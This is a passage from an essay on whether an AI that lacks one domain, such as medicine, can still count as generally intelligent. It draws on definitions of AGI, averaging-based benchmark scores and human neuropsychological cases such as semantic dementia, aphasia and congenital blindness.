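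If LeCun is right, every intelligence has gaps, so not understanding medicine would be nothing unusual. The gap might even make a system better at other things. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that training a model on several tasks can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for the model's capacity, and they doubt that an AI built to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either. But they also say that tasks help each other when they share structure. Medicine shares a lot with biology, so a system without medicine might well lose more than it gained. Medicine is also among the things people care about most, whereas human blind spots mostly cover things people have little reason to do unaided, like finding fish by echolocation.

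If Hassabis is right, it matters a great deal whether the system could learn what it is missing. A system that could learn medicine from a textbook has the ability he describes but hasn't used it yet. But if a screen enforces the gap, the system and screen together lack that ability for at least one computable subject, however much time and data they get.

### The claim that AI already has general intelligence

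Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks take a more relaxed view of breadth in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026. They answer yes. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and require enough breadth and depth. Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks. Depth means strong performance in those domains rather than superficial familiarity.

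*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, describes a view that sets no exact threshold for "enough" breadth, because any threshold would be arbitrary and clear cases are a sufficient guide. For example, humans are generally intelligent and a pocket calculator isn't, although it is superhuman at arithmetic.

According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, where Chen works, they think a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every subject, work like a human mind or surpass humanity. Humans still count as generally intelligent even though they can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.

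Chen and his colleagues then judge current language models as they would judge a person, by gathering evidence at three levels. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert work, including olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary discovery, which very few humans achieve. They argue that the best models had already reached the first two levels, and that this is more than anyone asks of a person.

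By these standards the system without medicine would probably qualify. It has mathematics, language and science, and its doctoral-level problems could come from physics, chemistry and engineering. Chen and his colleagues also say that a generally intelligent system doesn't need to understand human cultural references, so they accept at least one gap that would look very strange in an adult. They would care little whether the system could learn medicine later, since they call two chess masters equally good players even if one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. They define intelligence by performance, whereas Chollet would treat the difference between ten years and one as central.

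Relying on clear cases, such as humans and calculators, works less well for a system with a deliberate gap in its knowledge, because nobody has met an expert chemist who doesn't know that a fever means something is wrong. Such a system has the breadth of a human but, like a calculator, was built with a subject missing.

Several philosophers attacked the argument within days, and some of their objections concern gaps. In the comments at Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that the definition seems to shift. Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they reject critics' demand for control of a body as anthropocentric, citing Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Story is right that they need a better reason for leaving movement out. Otherwise a developer could excuse a system's ignorance of any subject in the same way, for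 example by calling it anthropocentric to require medicine.

Another commenter, Will Conner, found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must transfer its knowledge across domains and form new goals when circumstances change. That requirement would restore the difference between the two kinds of gap. A system that knows chemistry can transfer that knowledge to make sense of a medical textbook, but not if a screen discards the textbook.

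Tim Maudlin's older and more radical objection is that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible input, could do any task that takes place through a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. For Maudlin, the same answers can be good evidence of intelligence in a human and poor evidence in a machine, because we know different things about how each produces them. A look-up table is also the only system that could lose medicine without any side effects, since somebody could just delete those rows. The rest would work as well as before, which is another sign that the table never understood anything. Cameron Buckner noted in the same discussion that researchers can now intervene on a model's internal activity to learn how it processes information. The preeclampsia experiment did this for one diagnosis, so it is at least possible to show that a model isn't a look-up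 table in a particular case.

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) accuses Chen and his colleagues of breaking three rules for good definitions. He says they explain intelligence in terms of "cognitive" tasks, which is circular if a cognitive task is one that requires intelligence. He also says their definition includes mere imitations of intelligence, just as defining gold as a yellow metal could lead someone to mistake pyrite for gold. Finally, he says they list effects of intelligence, such as mathematics and science, instead of its essence, which he takes to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

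Feser doesn't think any computer has that ability, but if a machine did have it, its ignorance of medicine would hardly matter. On his account, intelligence is the source of skill in particular subjects, and immaturity or brain damage can block a skill without removing the source. His account therefore allows for gaps, but not unlimited ones. He jokes that one could defend the intelligence of a stone by saying that intelligent systems need not understand human culture, and he complains that Chen and his colleagues offer no criterion for when a system has departed too far from the human pattern.

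*Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog post, rejects the question itself. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so that an AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. Kenny Easwaran, in a comment at Daily Nous, thinks that people are clearly more general than thermostats or bacteria, but that certain animals, corporations, Wikipedia and some AI systems have ranges of generality too different from ours for either to count as "more general". He also suspects that much talk of general intelligence confuses human intelligence with Turing's universal computation, which applies directly to Hassabis's argument. A universal machine can do what any other machine does, but only if somebody gives it the right program, and it usually runs more slowly.

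Easwaran's framing fits the medicine example. A system that is better at chemistry than any human but knows less about fevers than a ten-year-old isn't simply more or less general than the ten-year-old. Anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much weight to give knowledge about fevers.

### Averages that punish a weak domain

An ordinary average counts a point the same in every domain. A system that scores 100 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth averages 91, the same as a system that scores 91 in all ten. Many people will feel that the average hides a flaw in the first system. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes this criticism of the ten-part AGI score of Hendrycks, Song and their colleagues, and uses a well-known family of averages to fix the problem.

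The family is the generalised means. For scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, the generalised mean with exponent $p$ is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The generalized mean is computed by raising each score to the power $p$, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power $1/p$. With $p = 1$ this is the arithmetic mean. With $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, in which low scores dominate because the formula averages reciprocals. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, but as $p$ approaches 0 its value approaches the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of all $n$ scores. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, and in that limit strengths elsewhere make no difference.

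For nine domains scored at 100 and one at 10, the arithmetic mean is 910/10 = 91. The geometric mean is the tenth root of $100^9 \times 10$, or about 79. The harmonic mean is $10/(9/100 + 1/10)$, or about 53. The ten scores are the same each time, so the drop from 91 to 53 comes entirely from how far each mean lets high scores make up for a low one.

Fourati doesn't pick one exponent but averages the results over all of them from −1 to 1:

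$$\text{coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

The system in the example scores about 77. GPT-5's arithmetic score was 58% in the figures that Fourati used (57% in the later version of the source paper), but its coherence score is only 24%. GPT-4's are 27% and 7%. GPT-5's coherence score is low mainly because it scored zero on long-term memory storage. Fourati also considers an imaginary successor that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean is only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean is about 55%, compared with 16% for GPT-5.

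A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are, and makes the harmonic mean impossible to calculate, since it requires dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces every zero with one millionth, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. This is why GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% in his table rather than zero, though his text describes it as near zero. The published results fit this replacement only if a perfect score counts as 1, although the main formula uses scores from 0 to 100.

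The size of this tiny number strongly affects the score. A system that scores 100 in nine domains and zero in medicine has a geometric mean of 25 if the floor is one millionth. The same system would score 50 with a floor of one thousandth and about 13 with a floor of one billionth. The score of a system with a complete gap would therefore depend largely on a number that Fourati chose to keep a single zero from making the whole mean zero.

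The table treats medicine as one of ten domains, with 100 in the other nine, and uses Fourati's floor for the zero.

| Medicine score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 25 | 0 | 38 |
| 1 | 90 | 63 | 9 | 56 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 | 77 |
| 25 | 92.5 | 87 | 77 | 86 |

The last row is roughly what a system would get by guessing on a quiz with four options per question. If the examiner asks for written diagnoses and the system gets none right, its coherence score is 38. If the examiner uses multiple choice and doesn't correct for guessing, the same system gets about 86. The arithmetic mean, despite its faults, hardly changes.

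The coherence score also gives the same 38 to a system that scores 38 in all ten domains and to one that is perfect in nine and useless in medicine. It is hard to believe that these are equally intelligent, since the second could do most of the world's intellectual work while the first would be mediocre at all of it.

Fourati favours a strict measure because, he argues, abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, learning needs long-term memory, and in engineering a machine is often only as good as its weakest part. He also points to the correlations between people's abilities that *g* summarises. The argument from dependence is good for memory, which almost every task uses, but less obviously so for medicine, which a bridge designer can do without on most days. The correlations don't settle the question, because they don't show what happens to the other abilities when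 one is missing. Human patients who have lost a single domain are better evidence on that.

Even for memory, the argument risks counting the same weakness twice. If GPT-5's lack of long-term memory had damaged its mathematics, its mathematics score should have been lower, which would already have lowered the ordinary average. But it got full marks in mathematics. Fourati could reply that the tests are too short to show how much a system without memory would struggle over weeks of work. That's plausible, but then longer tests would be a better remedy than a different average.

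Fourati notes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles, are closer to 24% than to its arithmetic mean of 58%. Two versions of the model got about 18% and 10%. Similarly, GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a set of hard language tasks. These comparisons are weak support, because two models are a small sample and percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable. An easier set of puzzles would have given scores closer to the arithmetic mean. Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence, and recommends publishing the arithmetic mean and the stricter measures together.

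### Who decides what counts as a domain?

All this assumed that medicine was one of the ten domains, but in the framework that Fourati scores, it falls under general knowledge. Suppose the system loses the two points for common sense because of its ignorance of health, so that it gets 80% for general knowledge and 100% for everything else. Its arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means and its coherence score are then all about 98%. The stricter measures give almost the same result as the arithmetic mean because averaging within general knowledge has already hidden the gap.

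Fourati also applies the geometric mean at that lower level in an appendix. GPT-4 got full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in culture, so its ordinary average was 80% but its geometric mean was about 6%. GPT-5's score for reasoning on unfamiliar problems falls from 70% to 19% or 5%, depending on whether the calculation weights the parts. If an examiner added medicine as a sixth part of general knowledge, a system that knew everything except medicine would get 10% for general knowledge. The same system could get about 98% overall if the examiner used ordinary averages within domains and a geometric mean between them.

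Splitting subjects more finely has the opposite effect. A complete gap in medicine brings the geometric mean down to 25 if medicine is one of ten equal domains, but only to 87 if it is one of a hundred. No count of the domains of human knowledge is obviously correct, and a developer who wanted a good score could split chemistry into organic, inorganic and physical.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think this problem has no solution. They imagine dividing the cognitive landscape into types of task, weighting each type, and combining the results with a formula that gives a low score to any system with a serious enough weakness. This is close to what Fourati does. They object that for any such model, another that is about equally plausible will give a very different result. They understand general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do,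 but see no way to reduce it to one number without arbitrary choices.

They expect AI to be "strange" by human standards, with superhuman ability in one place and surprising failures in another. If so, failing at something easy does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and a high score on one sort of test doesn't show broad ability. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that rising benchmark scores are not evidence that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because the available tests don't cover all of those requirements.

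Majumdar turns the dependence on tasks into mathematics. In his framework nobody can say simply that a system is an AGI. One has to say that it is an AGI relative to a family of tasks, a distribution giving the probability of each task, a way of measuring performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. The system must then satisfy nine axioms. The one about breadth is

$$\Pr_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

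Here $\tau$ is a task drawn at random from the distribution $\mu$, and $\Pi(\tau, A; B)$ is how well system $A$ performs it within budget $B$. $\theta$ is the pass mark for a single task, and $\delta$ is the tolerated rate of failure, so the system must pass all but a small fraction of the tasks drawn.

This axiom allows a system to fail at an entire subject, as long as that subject makes up a small enough share of the tasks. Suppose the tolerated failure rate is 5% and a system passes everything except medical tasks. It has enough breadth for an engineering firm where 3% of tasks need medical knowledge, but not for a hospital. If we weight tasks by spending, it also fails in the United States, where health care makes up more than a sixth of the economy. The axiom is a pass/fail rule, so excelling at chemistry can't make up for too many medical failures, and a few medical failures don't change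 the result.

Under Majumdar's axiom of adaptivity, the system takes the same kind of test after a limited amount of practice on the task. A system that can learn medicine within that practice also passes in the hospital, while one with an enforced gap still fails there. But the system that can learn medicine would still not meet the full definition in the hospital until it had learned it, because it must also satisfy the breadth axiom.

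Majumdar proves that generality is relative by considering a system that is good at one task and bad at another, with pass marks set between its two levels of performance. The system qualifies as general if all the probability is on the task it does well, and fails if all of it is on the other. The proof is correct, but each distribution it uses contains a single task, and no one would call a system general for passing one task. It shows that the choice of tasks can change the verdict, but not that sensible choices often do. In the case of medicine, sensible choices evidently do change it, as the engineering firm and the hospital show.

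Requiring good performance under every possible distribution of tasks, instead of choosing weights for them, is itself a choice, and a very strict one. Majumdar shows that, for a finite list of tasks, the lowest average performance over all possible distributions equals performance on the worst task, because one of the distributions consists of that task alone. This is the same as the strictest generalised mean, which counts only the lowest score, so a complete gap in anything on the list reduces the overall score to zero. Humans would also fail by this standard if the list included echolocation.

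Majumdar's theorem doesn't establish his further claim that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as an AGI. The theorem guarantees a failure only when the change is larger than the tolerated failure rate, so with a tolerance of 5% the change must exceed five percentage points. A system already close to its limit can fail after a smaller change. In the engineering firm, the system keeps its status until more than 5% of tasks are medical. Medical tasks start at 3%, so a rise of slightly more than two points is enough. If they started at 1%, it would take a rise of more than four.

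## Do people keep their general intelligence when they lack understanding of one domain?

The number of points a mind loses for lacking a domain depends on the choice of tasks. Whether its other abilities would survive without that domain is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from people. Some people lose their understanding of animals, or of language, after a brain injury. Others never acquire a proper understanding of numbers or colours. This section first considers what *g* implies, because the correlation between mental abilities can look like proof that a person can't be intelligent in some domains without the others.

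### Four explanations of g

Charles Spearman, who reported the pattern in 1904, thought it had a single cause. *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"* (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022) describes his theory that general intelligence, or *g*, is a stable trait that can't be observed directly but gives rise to test scores. Spearman sometimes equated it with "mental energy", according to *Specific Abilities in the Workplace*. If he was right, *g* affects the scores but doesn't depend on any of them. Someone who never learned medicine would have no less mental energy for chemistry as a result. Someone who lost their medical knowledge through an injury would also keep their other abilities, unless the injury damaged *g* too.

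Thomson's sampling theory explains correlations between tests without a common capacity. It assumes that the mind has many small processes, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a sample of them. *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap between Working Memory Capacity and Fluid Intelligence* says that, on this theory, the correlation between two tests is simply a function of the number of bonds they share. Suppose a chemistry test draws on processes 1 to 4 and a medical test on processes 3 to 6, and people differ in each process independently and by the same amount. The tests share two of their four processes, so the scores correlate at 0.5. A person who lacks processes 5 and 6 does badly in medicine but normally in chemistry. A person who lacks processes 3 to 6 fails medicine completely and also loses half of chemistry. The correlation across the population is 0.5 either way, so we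 can't use it to predict which loss to expect. In this model, it also makes no difference when the loss occurs.

Van der Maas and colleagues took a different explanation from ecology in 2006. As *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes it, each mental ability grows partly by itself and partly with help from others, as when language helps thinking develop and thinking helps language. Abilities that start out unrelated can then end up correlated, because a person who is strong in one gets a boost in the rest. This theory is called mutualism, and its equation adapts a model of animal populations:

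$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j\neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\,x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the current level of ability $i$, $a_i$ is its growth rate, $K_i$ is the level it would reach unaided, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps it. Growth stops when $x_i$ reaches $K_i + \sum M_{ij} x_j$, the unaided limit plus the help from the other abilities.

If ten abilities each have an unaided limit of 1, and each helps every other with a strength of 0.05, all ten end up at about 1.82. If one is missing from the start, the other nine reach only about 1.67, which is 8% lower. Taken literally, the equation gives the same result if the ability disappears in adulthood, because the other nine lose its support and gradually decline. But mutualism is a theory of development, and an adult may well keep the abilities that have already grown, even after losing one that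 helped them grow.

The 8% also depends on every ability helping every other. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* points out that the links in such a network can be sparse, weak or one-way. If the tenth ability benefited from the others but didn't help them, its absence wouldn't weaken them. Medicine probably benefits from other abilities more than it helps them. A medical student needs reading, biology and statistics, but few people get better at algebra by studying medicine.

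Two studies provide direct evidence that some abilities help each other grow, which is called mutualism. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, Kievit and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, and 566 of them again about a year and a half later. Those with larger vocabularies improved more at matrix puzzles, which involve finding the missing piece of a pattern, and those who were better at the puzzles gained more vocabulary. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8. In both studies, mutualism fitted the data better than rival explanations did. However, neither study tested what happens when an ability is missing, and vocabulary is unusually helpful because people learn most other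 subjects through words.

Kovacs and Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. It resembles Thomson's theory, but it separates executive processes, such as keeping information up to date or ignoring distractions, from processes that serve one domain. Nearly every test uses the executive processes. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes *g* on this theory as a statistical result of the overlap rather than a single thing in the mind, much as a share index rises when share prices rise but doesn't cause them to. The executive processes act as a bottleneck, so a person with weak ones does worse at almost everything, while a person who lacks medical knowledge does worse only at tasks that need it.

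Researchers have had some trouble finding these processes. In *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021) looked for them in tasks that required people to suppress responses, switch between rules and clear items from working memory, but the shared factors they found reflected general processing speed. This is a problem for the theory's account of what the shared part consists of, but not for its claim that the shared part is separate from knowledge of particular subjects.

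None of these four theories was designed to predict what happens when a domain is missing, but each has implications for it.

| Explanation of *g* | If a domain is missing from the start | If a person loses it as an adult |
|---|---|---|
| One common capacity (Spearman) | Other abilities develop normally | They survive, unless the injury also damages the common capacity |
| Overlapping samples of small processes (Thomson) | Other abilities suffer as far as they use the missing processes | The same |
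| Abilities that help each other grow (van der Maas and colleagues) | Other abilities end up lower, depending on how much help they miss | Little change at first, and perhaps a slow decline |
| Shared executive processes (Kovacs and Conway) | Other abilities develop normally if executive processes do | They survive, unless the injury reaches the executive processes |

So even a very strong *g* would not mean that a mind needs to understand every domain. Mutualism comes closest to implying this, but it predicts that lacking one ability would weaken the others only modestly, unless they depend heavily on it.

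### Why a correlation between people says little about one mind

People who know a lot of medicine may also tend to be good at physics because of schooling, health or *g*, even if people never use medical knowledge to think about physics. Similarly, cars with good engines tend to have good brakes because manufacturers of expensive cars spend money on both, but if a mechanic removes the brakes, the engine runs as well as before. The correlation describes differences between cars, not how the parts of one car depend on each other.

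Knowledge that everyone has adds nothing to *g*, however much other thinking depends on it, because something that doesn't vary between people can't correlate with anything. Almost every adult knows that a fever means something is wrong, that objects fall, and that other people have intentions. Most of what the system in the medicine example lacks is knowledge of this kind. Everyone who takes an intelligence test already has it, so the statistics of *g* can't show what would happen without it.

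*Binet's Error* similarly argues that differences in intelligence between people and the growth of intelligence within a person depend on different mechanisms. To learn whether a person can have general intelligence without understanding a particular domain, researchers have to study individuals who lack that understanding.

People can keep their general intelligence when a brain injury weakens one ability, but few injuries are that selective. *Cognition Disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, August 2026) studied 473 patients with damage to particular parts of the brain and mapped which injuries went with weaknesses in language, memory for new material, visuospatial ability and processing speed. It then removed the part of each ability shared with general intelligence (*g*). After this step, the four maps overlapped less, and in many cases an ability's separate location became visible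 for the first time. An injury can therefore damage one ability, something more general, or both, and a patient's poor score in one domain doesn't show which.

### People who lose their knowledge of living things

In 1984, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described four patients who had partly recovered from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. According to *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, these patients had great difficulty naming living things, such as spiders and ducks, or matching them to pictures. They also had trouble with foods, but they generally did better with objects such as umbrellas and wheelbarrows. This looks like the human equivalent of a capable system that doesn't understand medicine, since the patients lost a large and important domain but kept others.

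The patients kept some quite sophisticated concepts. *Is there a semantic system for abstract words?* reports that one of them, known as SBY, could explain 94% of the abstract words he was given but only 50% of the concrete ones. Evidently, people can still understand abstract ideas after losing much of their knowledge of ordinary objects. But defining a word is much easier than planning a budget or learning a new subject, so these scores are weak evidence about general intelligence.

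The loss was also less selective than it first appears. Later studies found that encephalitis patients tend to have weak knowledge of the world in general, with some categories worse than others. *Neuropsychological and psychiatric outcomes in encephalitis* found that patients with herpes encephalitis had normal perception but did badly at naming, at remembering their own past, and at two executive skills, producing words quickly and suppressing responses. If one of these patients struggled with an unfamiliar problem, it would be hard to know whether the cause was their lost knowledge of animals or the damage to their executive processes.

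Patients with the reverse pattern provide better evidence of separation. Warrington and Rosaleen McCarthy found two people who, after strokes, did better with living things than with inanimate objects. If living things were simply harder, these patients should have found them harder too. Because either category can be more impaired than the other, neither can depend entirely on the other.

Researchers still disagree about why the losses fall into these categories. Warrington and Shallice thought that people tell animals and foods apart mainly by how they look, and tools mainly by what they are for. An injury to the brain's store of visual information would then harm knowledge of animals most. *Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming* presents this theory alongside a rival one from Caramazza and Shelton, who argued that evolution produced specialised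 mechanisms for certain domains because recognising animals and plants mattered for survival.

Two exceptions favour Warrington's account. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* notes that patients who lose knowledge of living things often lose knowledge of musical instruments as well, and that knowledge of body parts tends to go with knowledge of artefacts. A violin isn't alive, but people may recognise it mostly by sight and sound. Caramazza and Shelton would also have to explain why a mechanism for animals should affect knowledge of violins.

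Under either theory, we are unlikely to find a patient who has lost medicine and nothing else. If Warrington and Shallice are right, injuries remove kinds of information, and each kind supports parts of many subjects. If Caramazza and Shelton are right, the brain does have separable domains, but only ones that evolved long ago, and pharmacology is too recent to be one of them. A developer who filters medical text out of a model's training data removes an academic subject. Brains don't seem to divide knowledge by academic subject, so these patients can show that knowledge is partly separable, but not that medicine can be separated from the rest.

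### When all concepts fade

Semantic dementia removes knowledge much more widely. It is a progressive disease in which the front parts of the temporal lobes waste away. Patients speak fluently and grammatically but say less and less. *An update on semantic dementia* describes patients who can repeat "violin" or "caterpillar" but have no idea what the words mean. They lose the meanings of rare words before those of common ones. Pictures don't help, and patients also fail nonverbal tests of colours, sounds and object use. They can still say words for concepts they have lost, just as the system in the medicine example might recite a leaflet it didn't understand.

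A widely used explanation is the hub-and-spoke account of concepts. Different regions of the brain, the spokes, hold information about how a thing looks, sounds and feels, and what people do with it. A hub in the front of the temporal lobes joins these features into one concept, so that a quack, a bill and a waddle all belong to a duck. Damage to one spoke mainly harms the concepts that rely on its information, while damage to the hub harms all concepts, whatever the subject and however they are tested.

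Encephalitis often damages the same region, so it is puzzling that patients lose knowledge of animals in particular. One proposed answer is that animals share more features than tools do. An injury that slightly scrambles every concept would then make a patient confuse a goat with a sheep before confusing a hammer with a saw. If so, even an apparently narrow loss may come from damage to all concepts, with the most similar ones affected most.

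Even people with semantic dementia, who lose knowledge across many domains, keep many other abilities. *The anterior temporal lobes are critically involved in acquiring new conceptual knowledge* tested seven patients chosen to cover the full range of severity. All had lost some knowledge, but they were well oriented in time and place, and other kinds of cognition were intact in all but the most severe cases. In *Semantic dementia Brazilian study of nineteen cases*, the patients kept their visuospatial skills and their memories of their own lives. They averaged only 21 out of 30 on a short dementia screening test, with scores from 11 to 29, but the test relies heavily on words and so exaggerates their general decline.

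Non-verbal reasoning usually seems to survive the early stages of semantic dementia. Clinicians have often described patients who could complete visual patterns or solve jigsaws long after they had forgotten what a lemon was. But arranging shapes is a rather limited kind of reasoning, and other studies are less encouraging. Three of the five patients in *Preservation of Person-Specific Semantic Knowledge in Semantic Dementia* had executive problems. The disease also spreads, so if a patient's reasoning declines after a few years, it is hard to say whether the loss of concepts harmed it or the disease just reached the parts of the brain used for reasoning.

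Someone with advanced semantic dementia probably hasn't kept general intelligence. They may still reason about shapes, but they can't understand a news story, choose the right tool or follow a recipe. They fall far short by any definition based on performance, since their understanding has faded in almost every domain. They also fall short by definitions based on learning, because the study of seven patients found that they had trouble combining features into new concepts. A patient with a badly damaged hub has lost much of the knowledge she would need to learn from any book, whereas someone who has lost only her knowledge of animals might relearn it from one.

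The most important difference is therefore between losing knowledge of a domain, as in the medicine example, and losing the ability to form concepts. If a developer removed medicine by damaging whatever a model uses to connect features into concepts, the result would be much closer to semantic dementia.

### Reasoning without language

Many philosophers have held that complex thought takes place in words. If they are right, people who lose language should also lose the capacity for complex thought. Researchers can test this by studying people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke.

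Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, tested two men with profound aphasia, S.A. and G.S. Both had extensive damage to the left side of the brain, including its language areas. They could not reliably tell who had splashed whom from the sentence "The diver splashed the dolphin", and they scored at or near chance on several grammar tests.

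In one reasoning test, each man saw a list of numbers and the list it turned into, and had to work out the rule. For example, 5 and 7 became 7, 5, 7, and 6 and 8 became 8, 6, 8. He then applied his guess to a new list, learned whether he was right, and continued until he got four problems in a row correct or ran out of problems. Some rules used arithmetic, and others removed repeats or rotated the list. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40. Neither man's score differed significantly from those of 40 healthy people of similar age.

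The two people with severe aphasia did even better on matrix puzzles, scoring 25 and 26 out of 30. These scores are 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages, or roughly the top 1% and the top 4%. Other people with severe aphasia have done well on tests of mathematics, reasoning about cause and effect, and working out what another person believes.

Kean and colleagues also scanned the brains of 29 healthy adults, each of whom did some of the reasoning tasks. The language areas responded strongly to sentences but hardly at all to harder logic. Their response to discovering a number rule was less than a quarter as large as their response to sentences. Discovering the rule relied mostly on a network that people use for many demanding tasks. Judging whether a conclusion followed from two premises used still other regions, so logical reasoning seems to have several parts.

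Even two patients are enough for this argument, because if adults needed grammar for logical reasoning, nobody could score in the top few per cent on matrix puzzles after losing it. But the researchers compared the men with other people, not with their own scores before their injuries, so the men may have reasoned even better before. The researchers also had no purely deductive test that the men could take without words, and they accept that a wider range of tasks would help.

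But other evidence seems to link aphasia with weaker reasoning. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, summarise earlier work in which patients with worse aphasia also did worse on matrix puzzles and on a card-sorting task with changing rules. In one of Baldo's studies, patients were most impaired on puzzles that required them to relate several features, and less impaired on those they could solve by matching patterns. A review of 47 works, cited in *Short-term memory and sentence comprehension in Catalan aphasia*, found that 61.3% of the studies reported lower non-verbal scores in people with aphasia than in healthy people.

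Kean and colleagues reply that the language areas lie close to areas with other functions, so a large stroke tends to damage both, and patients with worse aphasia also tend to have more damage elsewhere. This explains the correlation without assuming that reasoning depends on language. It also fits *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia*, an older study of 17 people with global aphasia, the most severe kind. Some had almost intact cognition, some had specific problems with attention and recognition, and some had severe impairments in general. How badly they understood speech did not predict which group they were in.

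Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. Most people who lose language probably lose other abilities too, but a few keep the rest at a very high level. Those few matter more for the claim that intelligence requires understanding of a particular domain.

Losing language is not quite the same as losing understanding. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* found that S.A. and another patient, P.R., could match many words to pictures, although neither could name any of the pictures aloud. S.A. wrote the names of 24 out of 60 pictures and P.R. wrote two. They evidently still had the concepts but had lost most of the means of expressing them. They therefore had plenty of concepts to reason with, whereas a system that doesn't understand medicine would lack the concepts it needed whenever a problem involved illness.

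### Domains that were missing from the start

All these patients learned the domain before they lost it. S.A. spoke English for decades before his illness, then took part in research for more than thirty years, so he had plenty of time to find other ways of doing things. He may have used language to learn to reason and then no longer needed it. Kean and colleagues explicitly leave open whether a child needs language to learn logic. Similarly, someone who once knew about animals may have learned from them what a kind or a cause is, and may keep those general ideas after forgetting what a duck looks like. A model trained without medicine never learned any general ideas from it, so people who lacked a domain from childhood are a closer match.

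Dyscalculia, a lasting difficulty with numbers, affects a few per cent of children. Many of them grow into adults who read widely and hold demanding jobs but can't work out a tip. Their measured intelligence is usually normal, but the diagnosis partly guarantees this, which weakens it as evidence that a mind can do without arithmetic. Until 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defined the disorder by comparing a person's mathematical ability with the level expected for their age, schooling and measured intelligence. The later edition dropped that comparison but still requires clinicians to check that an intellectual disability doesn't explain the problem better.

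If 60 of 100 children who can't learn arithmetic have low intelligence scores and 40 have normal ones, a clinic whose rules exclude children with low scores might diagnose dyscalculia only in the 40. It could then accurately report that every child with dyscalculia has normal intelligence, but this would leave out the other 60. The 40 cases show that poor arithmetic and normal intelligence can occur together, but not how often arithmetic fails on its own or whether the same cause usually damages other abilities too.

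People with dyscalculia also rarely lack all understanding of numbers. Most can count, know that ten is more than three, and use a calculator, whereas the system in the medicine example lacks even basic medical concepts. Many intelligence tests include some arithmetic, which slightly lowers the total scores of people with dyscalculia and may hide how well they do at everything else.

People born blind have no direct experience of colour, but they can still understand facts about it. Modern research shows that blind children understand that only the eyes can perceive colour, and that blind adults know orange is more like red than like blue. The philosopher John Locke was therefore too pessimistic in thinking that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He argued that someone might learn to say that marigolds are yellow but believe that "yellow" described how marigolds feel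 to the touch.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people of similar age and education to sort 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. Another 35 sighted people did some of the tasks online. The two main groups' piles agreed closely for shape (a correlation of 0.81) and texture (0.77), but much less for colour (0.35). No blind participant sorted the animals by colour the way sighted people did.

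Blind participants did worst on colour, although sighted participants described it in one or two words and agreed on it much more than on shape. If blind people learned appearances from what sighted people say, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Birds have feathers and wings, so a robin does too. Most land mammals have fur, so 30% of the blind participants said that elephants have fur, and half said that hippos do. The same reasoning led 55% of them to say that sharks have scales, because sharks are fish. Three quarters of sighted participants said that sharks have skin, but sharks do have scales, which are too small to see easily.

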